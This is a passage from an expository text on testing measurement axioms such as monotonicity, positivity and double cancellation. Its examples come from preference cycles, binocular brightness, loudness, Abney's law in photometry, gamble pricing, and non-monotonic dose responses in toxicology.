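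The employer chooses X over Y and Y over Z for their experience, but Z over X for intelligence. Tversky produced such cycles with five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Of 18 students, eight showed signs of the pattern in a first session and went on to the main experiment. Six of them had cycles in their majority choices, and the evidence was statistically significant for five. Because the main experiment included only these eight, it shows that people can have stable cycles, but not how common the cycles are.

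### Why the ranking comes first

Positivity and monotonicity both presuppose a ranking of outcomes, so a faulty ranking can make either axiom appear to fail. Under dominance, a search of eight shop applicants doesn't rank above a search of one. This violates positivity as worded, although no one has shown that the larger search leads to a worse hire. With a detection threshold of 0.02, a search of nine candidates ranks above a search of five, but adding one candidate to each produces a tie between ten and six. This violates two-way monotonicity, even though the true averages stay in the same order.

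Cycles in the ranking undermine the turning-point proof. The proof goes from "each extra unit of search helps" to "the outcome never falls", which requires transitivity. Without transitivity, two units could give a better outcome than one, and three a better outcome than two, while three still give a worse outcome than one.

The diagnosis should therefore begin with how the searches were compared. If they were compared by a single average, weak order holds, and the experimenter can go straight to testing monotonicity and positivity. If they were compared on several criteria, the experimenter should state the weights and check whether other weights change the conclusion. If they were compared in pairwise contests, the experimenter should compare every pair and count the cycles, because testing only neighbouring sizes, or testing every size against one fixed opponent, can hide cycles. If neighbouring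 sizes tie, sizes further apart are worth comparing.

A ranking can pass these checks and still be the wrong one, and other sciences have sometimes restored the axioms by choosing a different ranking. The three searches that average 5 tie when ranked by average, but someone who needs an outcome of at least 8 would never choose the third.

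## How can the axioms be tested when results are noisy?

Experimenters estimate averages from a limited number of runs, so a larger search can look worse than a smaller one by chance. Vision researchers had the same problem when they tested whether light in the left eye adds to light in the right. They found where addition fails, showed that chance did not explain the failure, and recovered an additive scale for part of the range.

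### When a dim light makes things darker

If you look at a bright object with a dark filter over one eye and then close that eye, the object seems to get brighter, although less light now enters the eyes. Letting dim light into a second eye can also make a scene look darker. Gustav Fechner described this effect in 1861, and it is now called Fechner's paradox.

In *Binocular brightness averaging and contour information* (Levelt, 1965), two observers adjusted pairs of unequal lights until they looked as bright as a pair of equal ones. Over most of the range, the matching brightness was a weighted average of the two luminances, with weights that sum to one. If the eyes have equal weights, 20 units in one eye and 40 in the other look like 30 in both. An average with fixed weights is still additive, because each light contributes a fixed amount, here half its luminance. But the rule failed when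 one eye received little light. With fixed equal weights, closing one eye would make everything look half as bright, which doesn't happen.

### Forty-nine pairs of lights

De Weert and Levelt (1974), in *Binocular brightness combinations*, tested additivity using only judgements of which disc looked brighter. Each eye could receive one of seven luminances (0, 10, 20, 31, 50, 63 or 79 candelas per square metre), giving 49 pairs of left-eye and right-eye lights. Two trained observers saw two discs side by side for half a second. Each observer made 2,401 judgements, comparing every pair shown as the left disc with every pair shown as the right disc. A pair's score was the number of times it was judged brighter in its 98 comparisons, with ties counting as half.

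As single numbers, these scores can't show whether the judgements behind them contained cycles.

The researchers arranged the scores in a table, with a row for each left-eye luminance and a column for each right-eye luminance. If extra light in either eye always helped, the scores would never fall as luminance increased along a row or column. They found 22 violations of this order for one observer and 29 for the other, almost all involving an unlit eye. When they left out the conditions with an unlit eye, the scores were almost perfectly ordered. Random errors would have disturbed the rest of the table too, so chance is a poor explanation for the violations.

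De Weert and Levelt found that no rearrangement of rows and columns did much to restore the order. If more light had always made things darker, listing the luminances in reverse would have restored it.

### What a two-factor table can test

Combining a left-eye light a with a right-eye light p is a kind of concatenation, but it differs from laying rods end to end. The two parts come from different sets, and an observer can't combine one pair of lights with another pair. The theory for such tables, additive conjoint measurement, looks for functions f and g such that

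(a, p) ranks at least as high as (b, q) exactly when f(a) + g(p) ≥ f(b) + g(q).

The counterpart of monotonicity is that two left-eye lights must rank in the same order whichever right-eye light accompanies both, and vice versa. An example from de Weert and Levelt shows that this condition isn't enough for an additive scale. The numbers are the brightness ranks of the nine combinations, with 9 the brightest.

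| Left-eye light | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| c | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Every row and column rises. But (a, q) beats (b, p) by 3 to 2, and (b, r) beats (c, q) by 8 to 7. An additive scale would therefore need

f(a) + g(q) > f(b) + g(p) and f(b) + g(r) > f(c) + g(q).

Adding these inequalities and cancelling f(b) and g(q) gives f(a) + g(r) > f(c) + g(p). But in the table, (a, r) is 4 and (c, p) is 6, which is the opposite order. The table therefore violates double cancellation, a condition named after the two terms that drop out.

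For rods, double cancellation follows from the axioms for concatenation. If a∘q ranks at least as high as b∘p, and b∘r at least as high as c∘q, monotonicity lets us combine the two left sides and the two right sides. After regrouping, both totals contain b∘q, and removing it leaves a∘r at least as high as c∘p. In the brightness experiment, this derivation would require combining pairs with pairs, so double cancellation needs its own test. For pooled searches built from identical units, double cancellation adds no constraint beyond monotonicity.

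Neither condition tests positivity, because f and g can take negative values. Testing positivity requires comparing each pair of lights with each of its lights alone, with the other eye left dark.

### Why the paradox breaks both axioms

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger proposed in 1926 that each eye's weight is its share of the total response. *Multisensory-inspired modeling and neural correlates for two key binocular interactions* gives the resulting formula for a left-eye response L and a right-eye response R:

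brightness = (L² + R²)/(L + R).

Taking the brightness as 0 when both eyes are dark, three levels of response give this table:

| Left-eye response | Right eye 0 | Right eye 2 | Right eye 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.7 | 10 |

A response of 10 in one eye combined with a response of 2 in the other gives 8.7, less than the 10 alone, so positivity fails. Monotonicity also fails, because a right-eye response of 2 gives a higher combined response than 0 does when the left eye is dark, but a lower one when the left-eye response is 10. Allowing negative values on the scale doesn't help, since g(2) would have to be both above and below g(0).

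### Leaving out the unlit eye

De Weert and Levelt next asked whether addition works when both eyes receive light. With six luminances per eye, there are 400 ways to choose three rows and three columns, and each is a possible test of double cancellation. They counted a violation as strong only if it didn't depend on a tie. Strong violations made up less than 5% for both observers, and the fitted scale values rose almost in proportion to luminance differences, in agreement with Levelt's earlier matches.

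Dropping the zero level leaves the scale without a natural zero, so it can show that two steps in luminance have equal effects but not that one light counts twice as much as another. It also removes every comparison between a pair and one of its parts. If those comparisons are restored, positivity still fails, because adding a dim light to a bright one can darken the scene.

The lower limit of the repaired range is also uncertain, because the experiment used no luminances between 0 and 10. De Weert and Levelt proposed a version of Schrödinger's formula in which each eye's response is a power of luminance, with allowances for a faint background light and a dominant eye. For one observer, the best exponent was 0.25. With 79 units in one eye, the formula predicts the darkest appearance when the other eye gets about 2. An experiment with lights of 0.5 and 2 should therefore show the paradox again,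 even though neither eye is dark. The evidence supports an additive scale for luminances from 10 to 79, but not for every light above zero.

The paradox also depends on the background. In *Binocular combination of luminance profiles*, Ding and Levi (2017) measured brightness matches with four observers and found the paradox strongest for bright discs on a dark background. It weakened as the background got lighter, until the eye seeing the brighter disc almost alone determined the perceived brightness. If that eye determined it completely, adding a dim light to one eye would increase brightness when the other eye was dark but make no difference when the other eye saw a bright light. Positivity and the two-way wording of monotonicity would then both fail, even though brightness never dropped.

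Averaging models do not require leaving out part of the range. De Weert and Levelt's formula covered all 49 pairs, and its predicted order had rank correlations of 0.957 and 0.972 with the observers' orders. It also fitted better than three versions of a more complicated model by the psychologist G. R. Engel, but De Weert and Levelt warn against giving this too much weight because their formula had more adjustable parameters. Like Engel's model, their formula assigns a brightness to each pair but no fixed contribution to each light.

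For search, one can likewise either keep an additive scale for search sizes before the turning point or describe the whole curve with a non-additive formula, such as the one Gao and colleagues fitted.

### How many violations are too many?

An earlier study found violations in under 5% of its tests and concluded that the loudness of two tones adds. Hubner and Ellermeier (1993), in *Additivity of loudness across critical bands*, point out that there is no rule for how low the violation rate must be to support that conclusion.

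The 5% result for brightness is less impressive than it looks, because even a table with no additive structure can rarely violate double cancellation. There are 42 ways to order the nine cells of a 3 × 3 table without ties so that every row and column rises, and only 6 of them violate double cancellation. If all 42 were equally likely, such a table would produce violations 14% of the time, which is the baseline for judging the 5%.

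Data can also pass a test because of the experimenters' assumptions. Gigerenzer and Strube (1983), in *Are There Limits to Binaural Additivity of Loudness?*, re-examined a 1972 experiment by Levelt and two colleagues on the loudness of sounds in the two ears. A full ranking needed 2,592 comparisons, but the listeners made only 450. The experimenters filled in the other 83% by assuming that more sound in either ear is louder. Gigerenzer and Strube calculated that the filled-in values alone passed double cancellation in 252 of 400 cases and could not be tested in the other 148. The published results averaged about 245 passes, 151 untestable cases and 4 violations, so the listeners' judgements hardly affected the outcome.

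Even a table that truly satisfies the tested axioms may have no additive scale. Gigerenzer and Strube cite simulations of tables with seven rows and five columns, in which 68% of those that satisfied both the ordering condition and double cancellation had no additive scale.

For their own experiment, they used a method that the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne had proposed in 1976. Let (a, q) stand for intensity a in the left ear and q in the right. The listener makes three adjustments, each many times:

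1. Adjust b until (b, r) sounds as loud as (a, q).
2. Using the median b, adjust c until (c, q) sounds as loud as (b, p).
3. Adjust d until (d, r) sounds as loud as (a, p).

If loudness adds, the first two matches imply f(a) + g(p) = f(c) + g(r), so c and d should agree. Each step yields a spread of settings, so a standard statistical test can show whether c and d differ by more than chance would explain.

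Twelve listeners, including the two researchers, took this test and a related one at two pitches and two intensity levels. In 33 of the 48 cases, at least one test showed a significant violation. With two tests per case at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about five such cases. The average differences were small, at 0.6 and 1.3 decibels, which may be why less sensitive methods missed them. Hubner and Ellermeier used the same approach for two tones in one ear and found violations for four of six listeners, and all six deviated in the same direction.

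One weakness of the method is that the second step treats the median b as exact. Any error in b shifts every setting of c without increasing their spread. Gigerenzer and Strube repeated the first step 41 times and the other two 20 times each. If the settings vary equally in every step and the error in b carries over fully to c, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 8%. This increase is far too small to explain 33 cases, but a less careful first step could raise the rate further.

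Gigerenzer and Strube suggest that addition works only when the two ears receive similar intensities, and that beyond a certain difference the ear receiving the more intense sound alone determines the loudness. This too restricts the domain, but the limit depends on the difference between the parts.

### Axioms about probabilities

Another approach builds the noise into the axioms. Falmagne (1980), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Extensive Measurement*, treats the outcome of comparing two objects as probabilistic and proves representation theorems for two such theories. A natural probabilistic version of monotonicity would require that if x beats y more than half the time, x∘z also beats y∘z more than half the time.

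For search, "more than half the time" could refer to single runs or to whole experiments. The chance that one run of x gives a better result than one run of y depends only on the searches. The chance that an experiment finds a higher average for x also depends on the number of runs, and it approaches 0 or 1 as the runs increase, unless the true averages are equal. An experimenter has to say which chance they mean, because the two can rank x and y differently.

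Adams (1965) uses only observable inequalities, without assuming that anyone can observe exact equality. *Transitive indistinguishability and approximate measurement with standard finite ratio scale representations* (2006) uses upper and lower measures instead of exact values. Inequalities can show a turning point but not a true plateau, because differences too small to detect could also produce a long run of ties.

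### A design for search

We can test monotonicity for search with a method based on the brightness experiment. We choose two sizes, a and b, and several additions, c. We then measure a, b, a with c, and b with c, and check whether changing c changes which of a and b gives the better result. The table shows what the fake-candidate model predicts when one candidate in 100 is fake, a is 1 and b is 9. Its last column gives the number of runs of each search needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

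| Added candidates (c) | 1 with c | 9 with c | Difference | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.495 | 0.822 | +0.327 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.728 | 0.821 | +0.093 | 120 |
| 5 | 0.807 | 0.811 | +0.004 | 84,000 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.785 | −0.036 | 1,300 |
| 50 | 0.587 | 0.543 | −0.044 | 1,900 |

The first and fourth rows are enough to refute monotonicity. Testing only an addition of 2 would show no reversal, and testing only an addition of 5 would take many runs without settling the question. Trying several additions, including large ones, guards against both problems. Detecting the reversal takes about a hundred times as many runs as detecting the initial gain, so an experiment just large enough to show that search helps will usually miss the violation.

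To test positivity, the experimenter also measures each c alone and compares every combination with both of its parts. Here, 9 pooled with 10 averages 0.785, while 9 and 10 each average 0.822 alone.

Some of the noise can be avoided by drawing 19 candidates and comparing the winner among the first 9 with the winner among all 19, instead of running separate searches of 9 and 19. On average, the same candidate wins both in 9 of every 19 runs, and the difference in those runs is exactly zero. Because the two results are related, the statistical test must use the difference within each run.

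If the ranking comes from pairwise contests, the experimenter also compares x with y, y with z, and x with z directly. A cycle in a small sample is weak evidence, because coin tosses would produce one a quarter of the time. If each search beats the next with probability 5/9, as in the earlier example of a cycle, about 630 contests per pair give an 80% chance of detecting each of the three advantages. Establishing the cycle requires detecting all three, and the chance of that is only 0.8³, or 51%.

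### Peaks that appear by chance

Suppose ten search sizes have the same true average, and an experimenter measures each with the same precision. The highest measured average is equally likely to occur at any of the ten sizes. Eight times out of ten, it occurs between the smallest and largest sizes, so the curve seems to rise to a peak and then decline. The winner's curse also makes the apparent peak too high, by about 1.5 standard errors on average.

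Testing the peak against its neighbours on the same data repeats the mistake. It is safer to use one set of runs to choose a small, a middle and a large size, then measure those three again with fresh runs and report a peak only if the middle size beats both others. If each comparison uses the 5% level, the chance of wrongly reporting a peak stays at or below 5%, because both comparisons must succeed.

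Testing every pair of ten sizes takes 45 comparisons. At the 5% significance level, about two of them can be expected to show a significant difference by chance, even if all the true averages are equal. Dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons controls this, but detecting a real difference then takes more runs.

Testing too few sizes hides real turns. In the fake-candidate model, someone who measured only searches of size 1 and 50 would conclude that search helps, but with only sizes 1 and 100 they would conclude that it hurts.

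A fitted curve can't replace measurements at the missing sizes. If its formula allows only one turning point, values read from it will never show two, just as the filled-in loudness comparisons could never violate double cancellation.

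## Where did a different way of ranking restore the axioms?

The researchers who tested brightness with two eyes kept their ranking and excluded the dimmest lights. In photometry, the measurement of visible light, researchers changed the ranking instead of restricting the range. Coloured lights violate monotonicity when people rank them by how bright they look, but largely satisfy it when people match them by making them flicker as little as possible. Similarly, people often put a higher price on the worse of two gambles, but hardly ever choose it when they see both.

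A new ranking may satisfy the axioms only because it measures a different property. That is true in photometry, but for gambles the new ranking arguably measures the original property better than the old one did.

### A red and a green that each match a white

Abney's law is named after William Abney, who measured coloured lights in the 1880s. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) sets standards for measuring light. According to its vocabulary entry *Abney's law*, if light A looks as bright as light B, and C looks as bright as D, then A and C shone together look as bright as B and D together. This is monotonicity for ties, where concatenation means superimposing lights.

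To test it, adjust a red light and a green light until each looks as bright as the same white. Adding green to both sides of the red match, and white to both sides of the green match, gives

red + green ~ white + green ~ white + white,

where ~ means "looks as bright as". The red and green together should therefore match the doubled white. For most observers they don't. In an illustration from York University, the mixture is a yellow that looks dimmer than the white. Monotonicity therefore fails, and no additive scale fits the ranking, not even a signed one.

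Howett (1986), in *Linear Opponent-Colors Model Optimized for Brightness Prediction*, describes an explanation by the vision researcher S. L. Guth. Guth treats each light as an arrow with three components: A for the overall amount of light, T for red against green and D for blue against yellow. The arrow's length gives the brightness,

B = √(A² + T² + D²),

and mixing two lights adds their arrows. Red and green pull T in opposite directions, so part of what made each look bright cancels. In a 1973 version of the formulas, the arrows for a red of 650 nanometres and a green of 520 are at about 89° to each other. If each looks as bright as a white of 100 units, together they should match a white of about 143, whereas addition requires 200.

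Guth calls this subadditivity. In the opposite failure, superadditivity, a mixture looks brighter than the sum of its parts. Howett reports that both occur, but that subadditivity is more common and more extreme. In a 1982 experiment that mixed white light with light of a single wavelength, some wavelengths gave superadditivity in pale mixtures and subadditivity in vivid ones. Guth's arrows can't produce superadditivity, because one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together. Howett got both failures from a similar formula by replacing the squares with powers of about 0.82. His formula closely fitted an earlier experiment on 96 colours, but predicted the switch between pale and vivid mixtures in the wrong direction.

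Neither kind of failure means that adding light makes things look dimmer. In the example, the red and green mixture matches a white of 143, so it still looks brighter than either light alone. Monotonicity fails there but positivity holds, as with the search teams whose areas overlapped.

For some other pairs, Guth's formulas do predict a drop. When two arrows are more than 90° apart, adding a little of one shortens the total. The same red and a blue of 470 nanometres are about 107° apart. If the red matches a white of 100, adding a blue that matches a white of 29 should lower the brightness to about 96. By contrast, Howett's formula gives the strongest superadditivity for mixtures of long and short wavelengths, such as red and blue.

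Yaguchi and Ikeda (1982), in *Nonlinear nature of the opponent‐color channels*, matched two-colour mixtures to a white and found a marked loss of brightness, especially where the hues cancelled. They present this as a failure of additivity, which can occur without the mixture looking dimmer than one of its parts. The evidence is therefore much firmer against monotonicity than against positivity.

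### Matching lights by their flicker

In flicker photometry, two coloured lights alternate rapidly in the same place, and the observer adjusts the strength of one until the flicker is least noticeable. The lights then count as equal, and the observer never has to judge how bright either one looks.

In *Color weight photometry*, Koenderink, van Doorn and Gegenfurtner (2018) link flicker matching to nerve cells that respond to fast changes and add up signals from two of the eye's three kinds of colour receptor. This would explain why flicker matches obey Abney's law. If a light's effect on these cells is a weighted sum of the two signals, two lights with equal effects still match after lights with equal effects are added to them.

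In 1924, the CIE adopted a standard curve, V(λ), for the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength λ. To calculate luminance, we multiply the energy at each wavelength by V(λ) and add the results. Luminance is therefore additive by definition, but we need evidence that people's matches agree with the calculation.

*Does lighting need more photopic luminous efficiency functions?* (Schanda, Morren and colleagues, 2002) describes luminance as based mainly on flicker photometry, but other methods contributed to the standard. In *Visibility of Radiant Energy*, Gibson and Tyndall had 52 observers match the brightness of lights in steps. At each step the observers compared two lights of nearly the same colour, and a chain of steps linked very different colours. Over 250 people contributed to the standard, according to a workshop summary from the BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures.

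In 1972, researchers tried four methods on the same four observers:

- flicker photometry;
- the minimally distinct border, in which two coloured fields touch and the observer adjusts one until the edge between them is as faint as possible;
- direct brightness matching against a white;
- step-by-step brightness matching.

The border method obeyed Abney's law. Its results agreed well with those from flicker photometry and with a corrected version of the 1924 standard. The two brightness methods agreed fairly well with each other but gave very different results from the border and flicker methods. The researchers concluded that brightness matches depend on two signals, one for the amount of light and one for its colour, and that border matches depend only on the first.

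The same observers can therefore satisfy or violate the axiom, depending on what they are trying to match. This is awkward for the 1924 standard because some of its data came from step-by-step matching. The law's validity also depends strongly on viewing conditions, as the CIE warns in a note to the law.

### What luminance leaves out

Making luminance additive means that it underestimates how bright coloured lights look, as Hellwig, Stolitzka and Fairchild (2022) also report in *Why Achromatic Response is not a Good Measure of Brightness*. Most people find a strong red considerably brighter than a white of the same luminance. On a typical screen, full-strength red, green and blue have luminances in a ratio of about 3:6:1. A full-strength blue therefore has about the same luminance as red and green together at a tenth of their strength. Koenderink and colleagues point out that this mixture,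 nominally a yellow, looks a dark, drab brown. A sensitivity curve based on brightness has existed since 1988, but few people use it, because brightness is not additive.

Koenderink and colleagues asked 17 people to balance pairs of screen colours in eight tasks. One was flicker photometry. Another used the legibility of coloured letters on a coloured background, and in a third, people judged when two coloured discs had equal visual weight.

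For one observer, the flicker settings implied weights of 0.231 for red, 0.590 for green and 0.179 for blue, close to the 0.223, 0.602 and 0.175 calculated from the screen's measured luminances. In the disc task, a weighted sum explained 23% of the variation in the same observer's settings, while a rule that counts only the strongest of the three colours explained 57%, with nearly equal weights. If the weights were exactly equal, adding full-strength green to full-strength red would make no difference under this rule, so positivity and the two-way wording of monotonicity would both fail.

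Several observers repeated the letter and disc tasks fifteen times. Each person's settings varied by far less than the difference between the two tasks, so random error doesn't explain that difference.

Luminance therefore measures a different property, not brightness more accurately. Someone who learns that a red and a white have equal luminance still reliably sees the red as brighter. Luminance is useful, since the legibility settings followed it even more closely than the flicker settings did.

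Researchers disagree about how fundamental that property is. Herrera, Chubb and colleagues (2022), in *Color scrambles reveal red and green*, treat luminance as the activation of a particular visual mechanism that registers the pattern of light intensity. Koenderink and colleagues call it "perhaps more of a convenience than a fact", because their eight tasks gave results ranging from luminance to the strongest-colour rule.

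### A better prize and a lower price

Under consequence monotonicity, if two gambles differ in only one prize, the one with the better prize is the better gamble. Birnbaum, Coffey and colleagues (1992), in *Utility Measurement*, found that the prices people assign to gambles can violate this rule. They asked 53 students for the most a buyer should pay for each gamble, the least a seller should accept and a fair price. One gamble offered a 95% chance of $96 and otherwise nothing. Another offered the same chance of $96 and otherwise $24, so it could never pay less.

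On average, the students put a higher price on the gamble that might pay nothing. They did so from all three viewpoints, and again when the chance of $96 was 80% or 90%, which makes nine results. If each result were a coin toss, all nine would favor that gamble once in 512 times. But the same students produced all nine, so the results aren't independent and the true odds are less extreme.

Birnbaum and colleagues suggest that people give an unlikely prize less weight when it is zero. In their model, a lower prize with a 5% chance gets 18% of the weight if it is $0 and 33% if it is $24. From the seller's viewpoint, the two gambles are then worth

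0.82 × 96 + 0.18 × 0 ≈ 79 and 0.67 × 96 + 0.33 × 24 ≈ 72.

The weights come from the same prices, so this calculation describes the reversal without independently confirming it.

People may be bad at naming prices, so in *Violations of Monotonicity and Contextual Effects in Choice-Based Certainty Equivalents* Birnbaum had 46 students choose between gambles and cash instead. Each gamble came with a list of cash amounts, and the students circled every amount they preferred to the gamble. Birnbaum took the smallest circled amount as the gamble's cash value. Each student used one set of lists with mostly low amounts and another with mostly high ones. The table gives average cash values in dollars for gambles on $96.

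| Chance of $96 | Low list, otherwise $0 | Low list, otherwise $24 | High list, otherwise $0 | High list, otherwise $24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53.8 | 56.4 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| 80% | 74.0 | 69.4 | 78.2 | 74.3 |
| 95% | 79.2 | 77.3 | 82.8 | 79.4 |

At 50% the better gamble had the higher value, but at 80% and 95% the worse one did. In the four comparisons at those higher chances, 70% of the students valued the worse gamble more at least once. The instructions made this result less likely, because they told students to prefer a gamble to any amount below its lowest prize, which ruled out values under $24 for the better gamble only. Birnbaum and Thompson (1996) later replicated the violations.

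Cash values also depended heavily on the list. A 5% chance of $48 pays $2.40 on average, but its cash value was $14.61 with the low list and $26.67 with the high one.

### Seeing both gambles at once

Having people choose directly between two gambles restores consequence monotonicity, but having them choose between gambles and cash doesn't. Birnbaum describes an earlier experiment with Sutton in which people very rarely chose the worse gamble when they saw both together, although the prices they gave for the same gambles violated consequence monotonicity.

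von Winterfeldt, Chung and colleagues (1997), in *Tests of Consequence Monotonicity in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, accept that the property holds in direct comparisons and ask whether the violations in cash values are real. They found fewer than earlier studies had. A model of random error led them to conclude that most of these came from noise in estimating the cash values, so they did not reject the property.

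Ho, Regenwetter and colleagues (2005), in *An alternative perspective on von Winterfeldt et al.'s (1997) test of consequence monotonicity*, reanalysed the main experiment with a probabilistic version of the property and repeatedly resampled the data to estimate the effect of chance. The original researchers had found the most pronounced violations with a choice procedure called QUICKINDIFF, but Ho and colleagues found no sign of any there. They did find possible violations in the prices people stated and with a procedure called PEST, which adjusts a cash amount until a person chooses it over the gamble half the time.

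Noise is unlikely to explain all of Birnbaum's results. Errors that are equally likely in both directions can put the worse gamble ahead in at most half of all comparisons. But half of Birnbaum's students put the worse gamble ahead more often than not, and only a quarter usually put the better one ahead.

### Changing a prize or adding a gamble

Consequence monotonicity and the extensive axiom share a name but involve different operations. Consequence monotonicity is about replacing one prize in a gamble with a better one. The extensive axiom is about adding the same thing to both sides of a comparison, so it needs a way to combine gambles, such as receiving both.

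A ranking can satisfy one and violate the other. Suppose three tickets depend on the same coin toss. Ticket X pays $110 on heads, Y pays $100 on tails, and Z pays $100 on heads. Someone who dislikes risk may still prefer X to Y for its larger prize. But X and Z together pay $210 on heads and nothing on tails, while Y and Z together pay $100 either way, so the same person may well prefer Y and Z.

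For example, if a payment is worth its square root, X has a higher average value than Y (5.24 to 5.00), but X and Z together have a lower average value than Y and Z together (7.25 to 10.00). Adding Z reverses the ranking, which violates the extensive axiom. Consequence monotonicity still holds, because increasing any payment increases the average value.

*Receiving Two Consequences* (2000) separately tested the extensive version of monotonicity by checking whether adding the same lottery to two alternatives changed which one people chose. The data didn't reject monotonicity, but this doesn't show that the axiom holds, since an experiment can miss small violations. The result is still better evidence for an additive scale than the direct choices between Birnbaum's gambles, which involved no addition.

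### Would people correct the old ranking?

To judge whether a new ranking changes the subject, it helps to ask what people do when the two rankings disagree. The same question applies to any new ranking for search. With coloured lights, the red goes on looking brighter, so people have nothing to correct. With gambles, someone who has priced the worse one higher can compare the prizes and see that the other never pays less. If they then change their prices, direct choice was the better measure of what they preferred. Consistent with this, Birnbaum reports that violations became less common when researchers printed the key gambles on the same page.

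Direct choice has a weakness too, because it reveals little about how much people value the gambles. People can choose correctly between Birnbaum's gambles just by noticing that $24 is better than nothing, without working out what either gamble is worth to them. Their choice may reflect a simple rule for comparing prizes.

The new ranking can also fail once it includes cash. With the low list, the worse gamble had an average value of $79.20 and the better one $77.30. Someone with those values would choose the worse gamble over $78, and $78 over the better gamble. In a direct choice, the same person would presumably take the better gamble over the worse one. These choices form a cycle, which violates weak order. Birnbaum doubts that any one person would keep up such a cycle, but to avoid it, the person would have to change either the cash values or the direct choice.

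For some purposes, the price is what matters. Birnbaum gives the example of a savings company that promises investors 25% of their money back in the unlikely event that it goes bankrupt. The promise could make the investment seem worse. If the company wants to know what customers will pay when they see only one offer, asking them to compare the offers with and without the promise side by side would not measure that.

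## How does a dose scale survive when a higher dose has less effect?

Ten milligrams of caffeine is twice as much as five, whatever effect either amount has on an animal. Toxicologists measure dose by mass, so a response that rises and then falls doesn't invalidate their scale. It only changes how they work out which doses are safe. Such a response is a bigger problem for hormone tests and attitude questionnaires, where the response is the main evidence of how much is present. Laboratories deal with a falling signal by diluting the sample. Psychologists can treat agreement with a statement as a sign that a person's attitude is close to it.

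### Doses that a balance can rank

In experiments, moderate doses of caffeine make rats and mice move about more, but this effect fades at large doses. Toxicologists call this a non-monotonic dose response. Because the term describes the shape of a curve, "turning response" is a less confusing name in discussions that also involve the monotonicity axiom.

Two effects that each increase with dose can combine into a net effect that rises and then falls. For example, suppose d units of a drug stimulate an animal by 12d/(d + 1) and sedate it by d.

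| Dose | Stimulation | Sedation | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The dose scale survives because it requires only that doses add on a balance, where doses of 2 and 3 together still balance a dose of 5. Monotonicity would fail if we ranked doses by net effect, because two units do better than one but five do worse than three.

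Alcohol may work in a similar way. In one rat experiment, low doses of ethanol stimulated movement but higher doses did not. Acetate, which the body makes from ethanol, only suppressed movement, so it could cause some of the sedation at high doses.

### Six checks on a turning response

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in food for the European Union. Its scientific committee took up turning responses in More, Benford and colleagues (2021), *Opinion on the impact of non-monotonic dose responses on EFSA's human health risk assessments*. The committee started from a 2016 review that Beausoleil and colleagues had carried out for EFSA. They collected experiments with at least five dose groups in which there were reported signs of a turn, and asked six questions about each data set:

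1. Could random variation around a flat line explain the turn?
2. Could random variation around a curve that only rises or only falls explain it?
3. Could a single stray dose group explain it?
4. Is the effect in one of the two directions smaller than 5%?
5. Is the curve too steep to be biologically realistic?
6. Does the curve have more or fewer than two directions?

A data set passes a check when the answer is no. The reviewers used statistical tests for the first two checks and inspected plots for the others. They analysed 179 data sets from live animals, of which 10 passed all six checks and 36 passed five. These are counts of data sets, and one study can supply several. The counts also don't measure how common turning responses are, because the reviewers looked for experiments with reported turns.

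When doses are ranked by response, passing the first two checks is already evidence against monotonicity. The fourth and sixth checks are stricter than they need to be to refute monotonicity, because a small reversal or a curve that changes direction twice also refutes it.

A genuine turn can fail the third check. Data from all three caffeine studies failed it, because one dose group could account for the turn in each. But the checks use only one data set at a time, and a turn that recurs in separate experiments is unlikely to be a stray result every time. More and colleagues accepted the caffeine responses as real and biologically plausible.

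They also used a method that simulates 10,000 curves from each data set and counts how many change direction. Its results can depend on how the simulation draws its samples. For sperm count in rats exposed to the chemical bisphenol A, one way of sampling gave a 48% probability of a U-shaped response, and another gave zero. The committee concluded that no statistical method is yet a gold standard.

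### Finding a safe dose on a curve that turns

Assessors calculate a safe limit from a reference point, which is often the highest dose at which an experiment found no harm. Suppose a substance is harmful at 1 and 100 milligrams but not at 10. Researchers who test only 10 and 100 will find no harm at 10, and may wrongly assume that every smaller dose is safe.

More and colleagues therefore ask where the turn occurs. If the turn is at the high end of the doses, the usual method still works because the reference point lies below the turn. If it is at the low end, what they do next depends on the kind of effect. For an effect on the whole animal, such as a change in body weight, they look for support from further experiments. For an earlier effect, such as a change in a hormone, they ask whether it leads to harm. They also advise caution with benchmark doses, which are alternative reference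 points that assessors calculate from a fitted curve.

The committee found turning responses particularly relevant for substances that act on receptors, the molecules cells use to detect hormones and other signals. A low dose may stimulate a receptor that a higher dose blocks. If the response that turns is the most sensitive effect, the reference point should be based on it. Tropane alkaloids, a group of plant toxins, slow the heart at low doses and speed it up at higher ones. EFSA based its limit on the highest dose that did not slow the heart, which protects against both effects. "Highest" refers to mass, so the assessors needed the dose scale even to describe how the response turned.

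Bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in some plastics, had more data sets with reported reversals in the dose response than any other substance in EFSA's remit. None of the 35 data sets passed all six checks, and the findings conflicted. Semen quality was best at middle doses in one mouse study, sperm count was reportedly lowest at middle doses in a rat study, and a large US research programme, CLARITY-BPA, found neither pattern.

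Some researchers in that programme reported an abrupt change in the mammary glands of young rats between 25 and 250 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. More and colleagues object that the researchers seem to have used the data to choose where to place this step. Neither a straight line nor a quadratic curve gave a significant fit to the same data. Two other outcomes from the programme passed at least five checks, but no earlier study had found them. The committee saw no clear sign of a response to BPA that reverses direction as the dose rises, and none in the effects relevant to its reference point.

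The evidence was stronger for DEHP, a chemical that softens plastics. In one rat experiment, 10 milligrams per kilogram a day raised testosterone and brought puberty forward from 41.5 days of age to 39.7. At 750 milligrams, testosterone fell and puberty came at 46.3 days.

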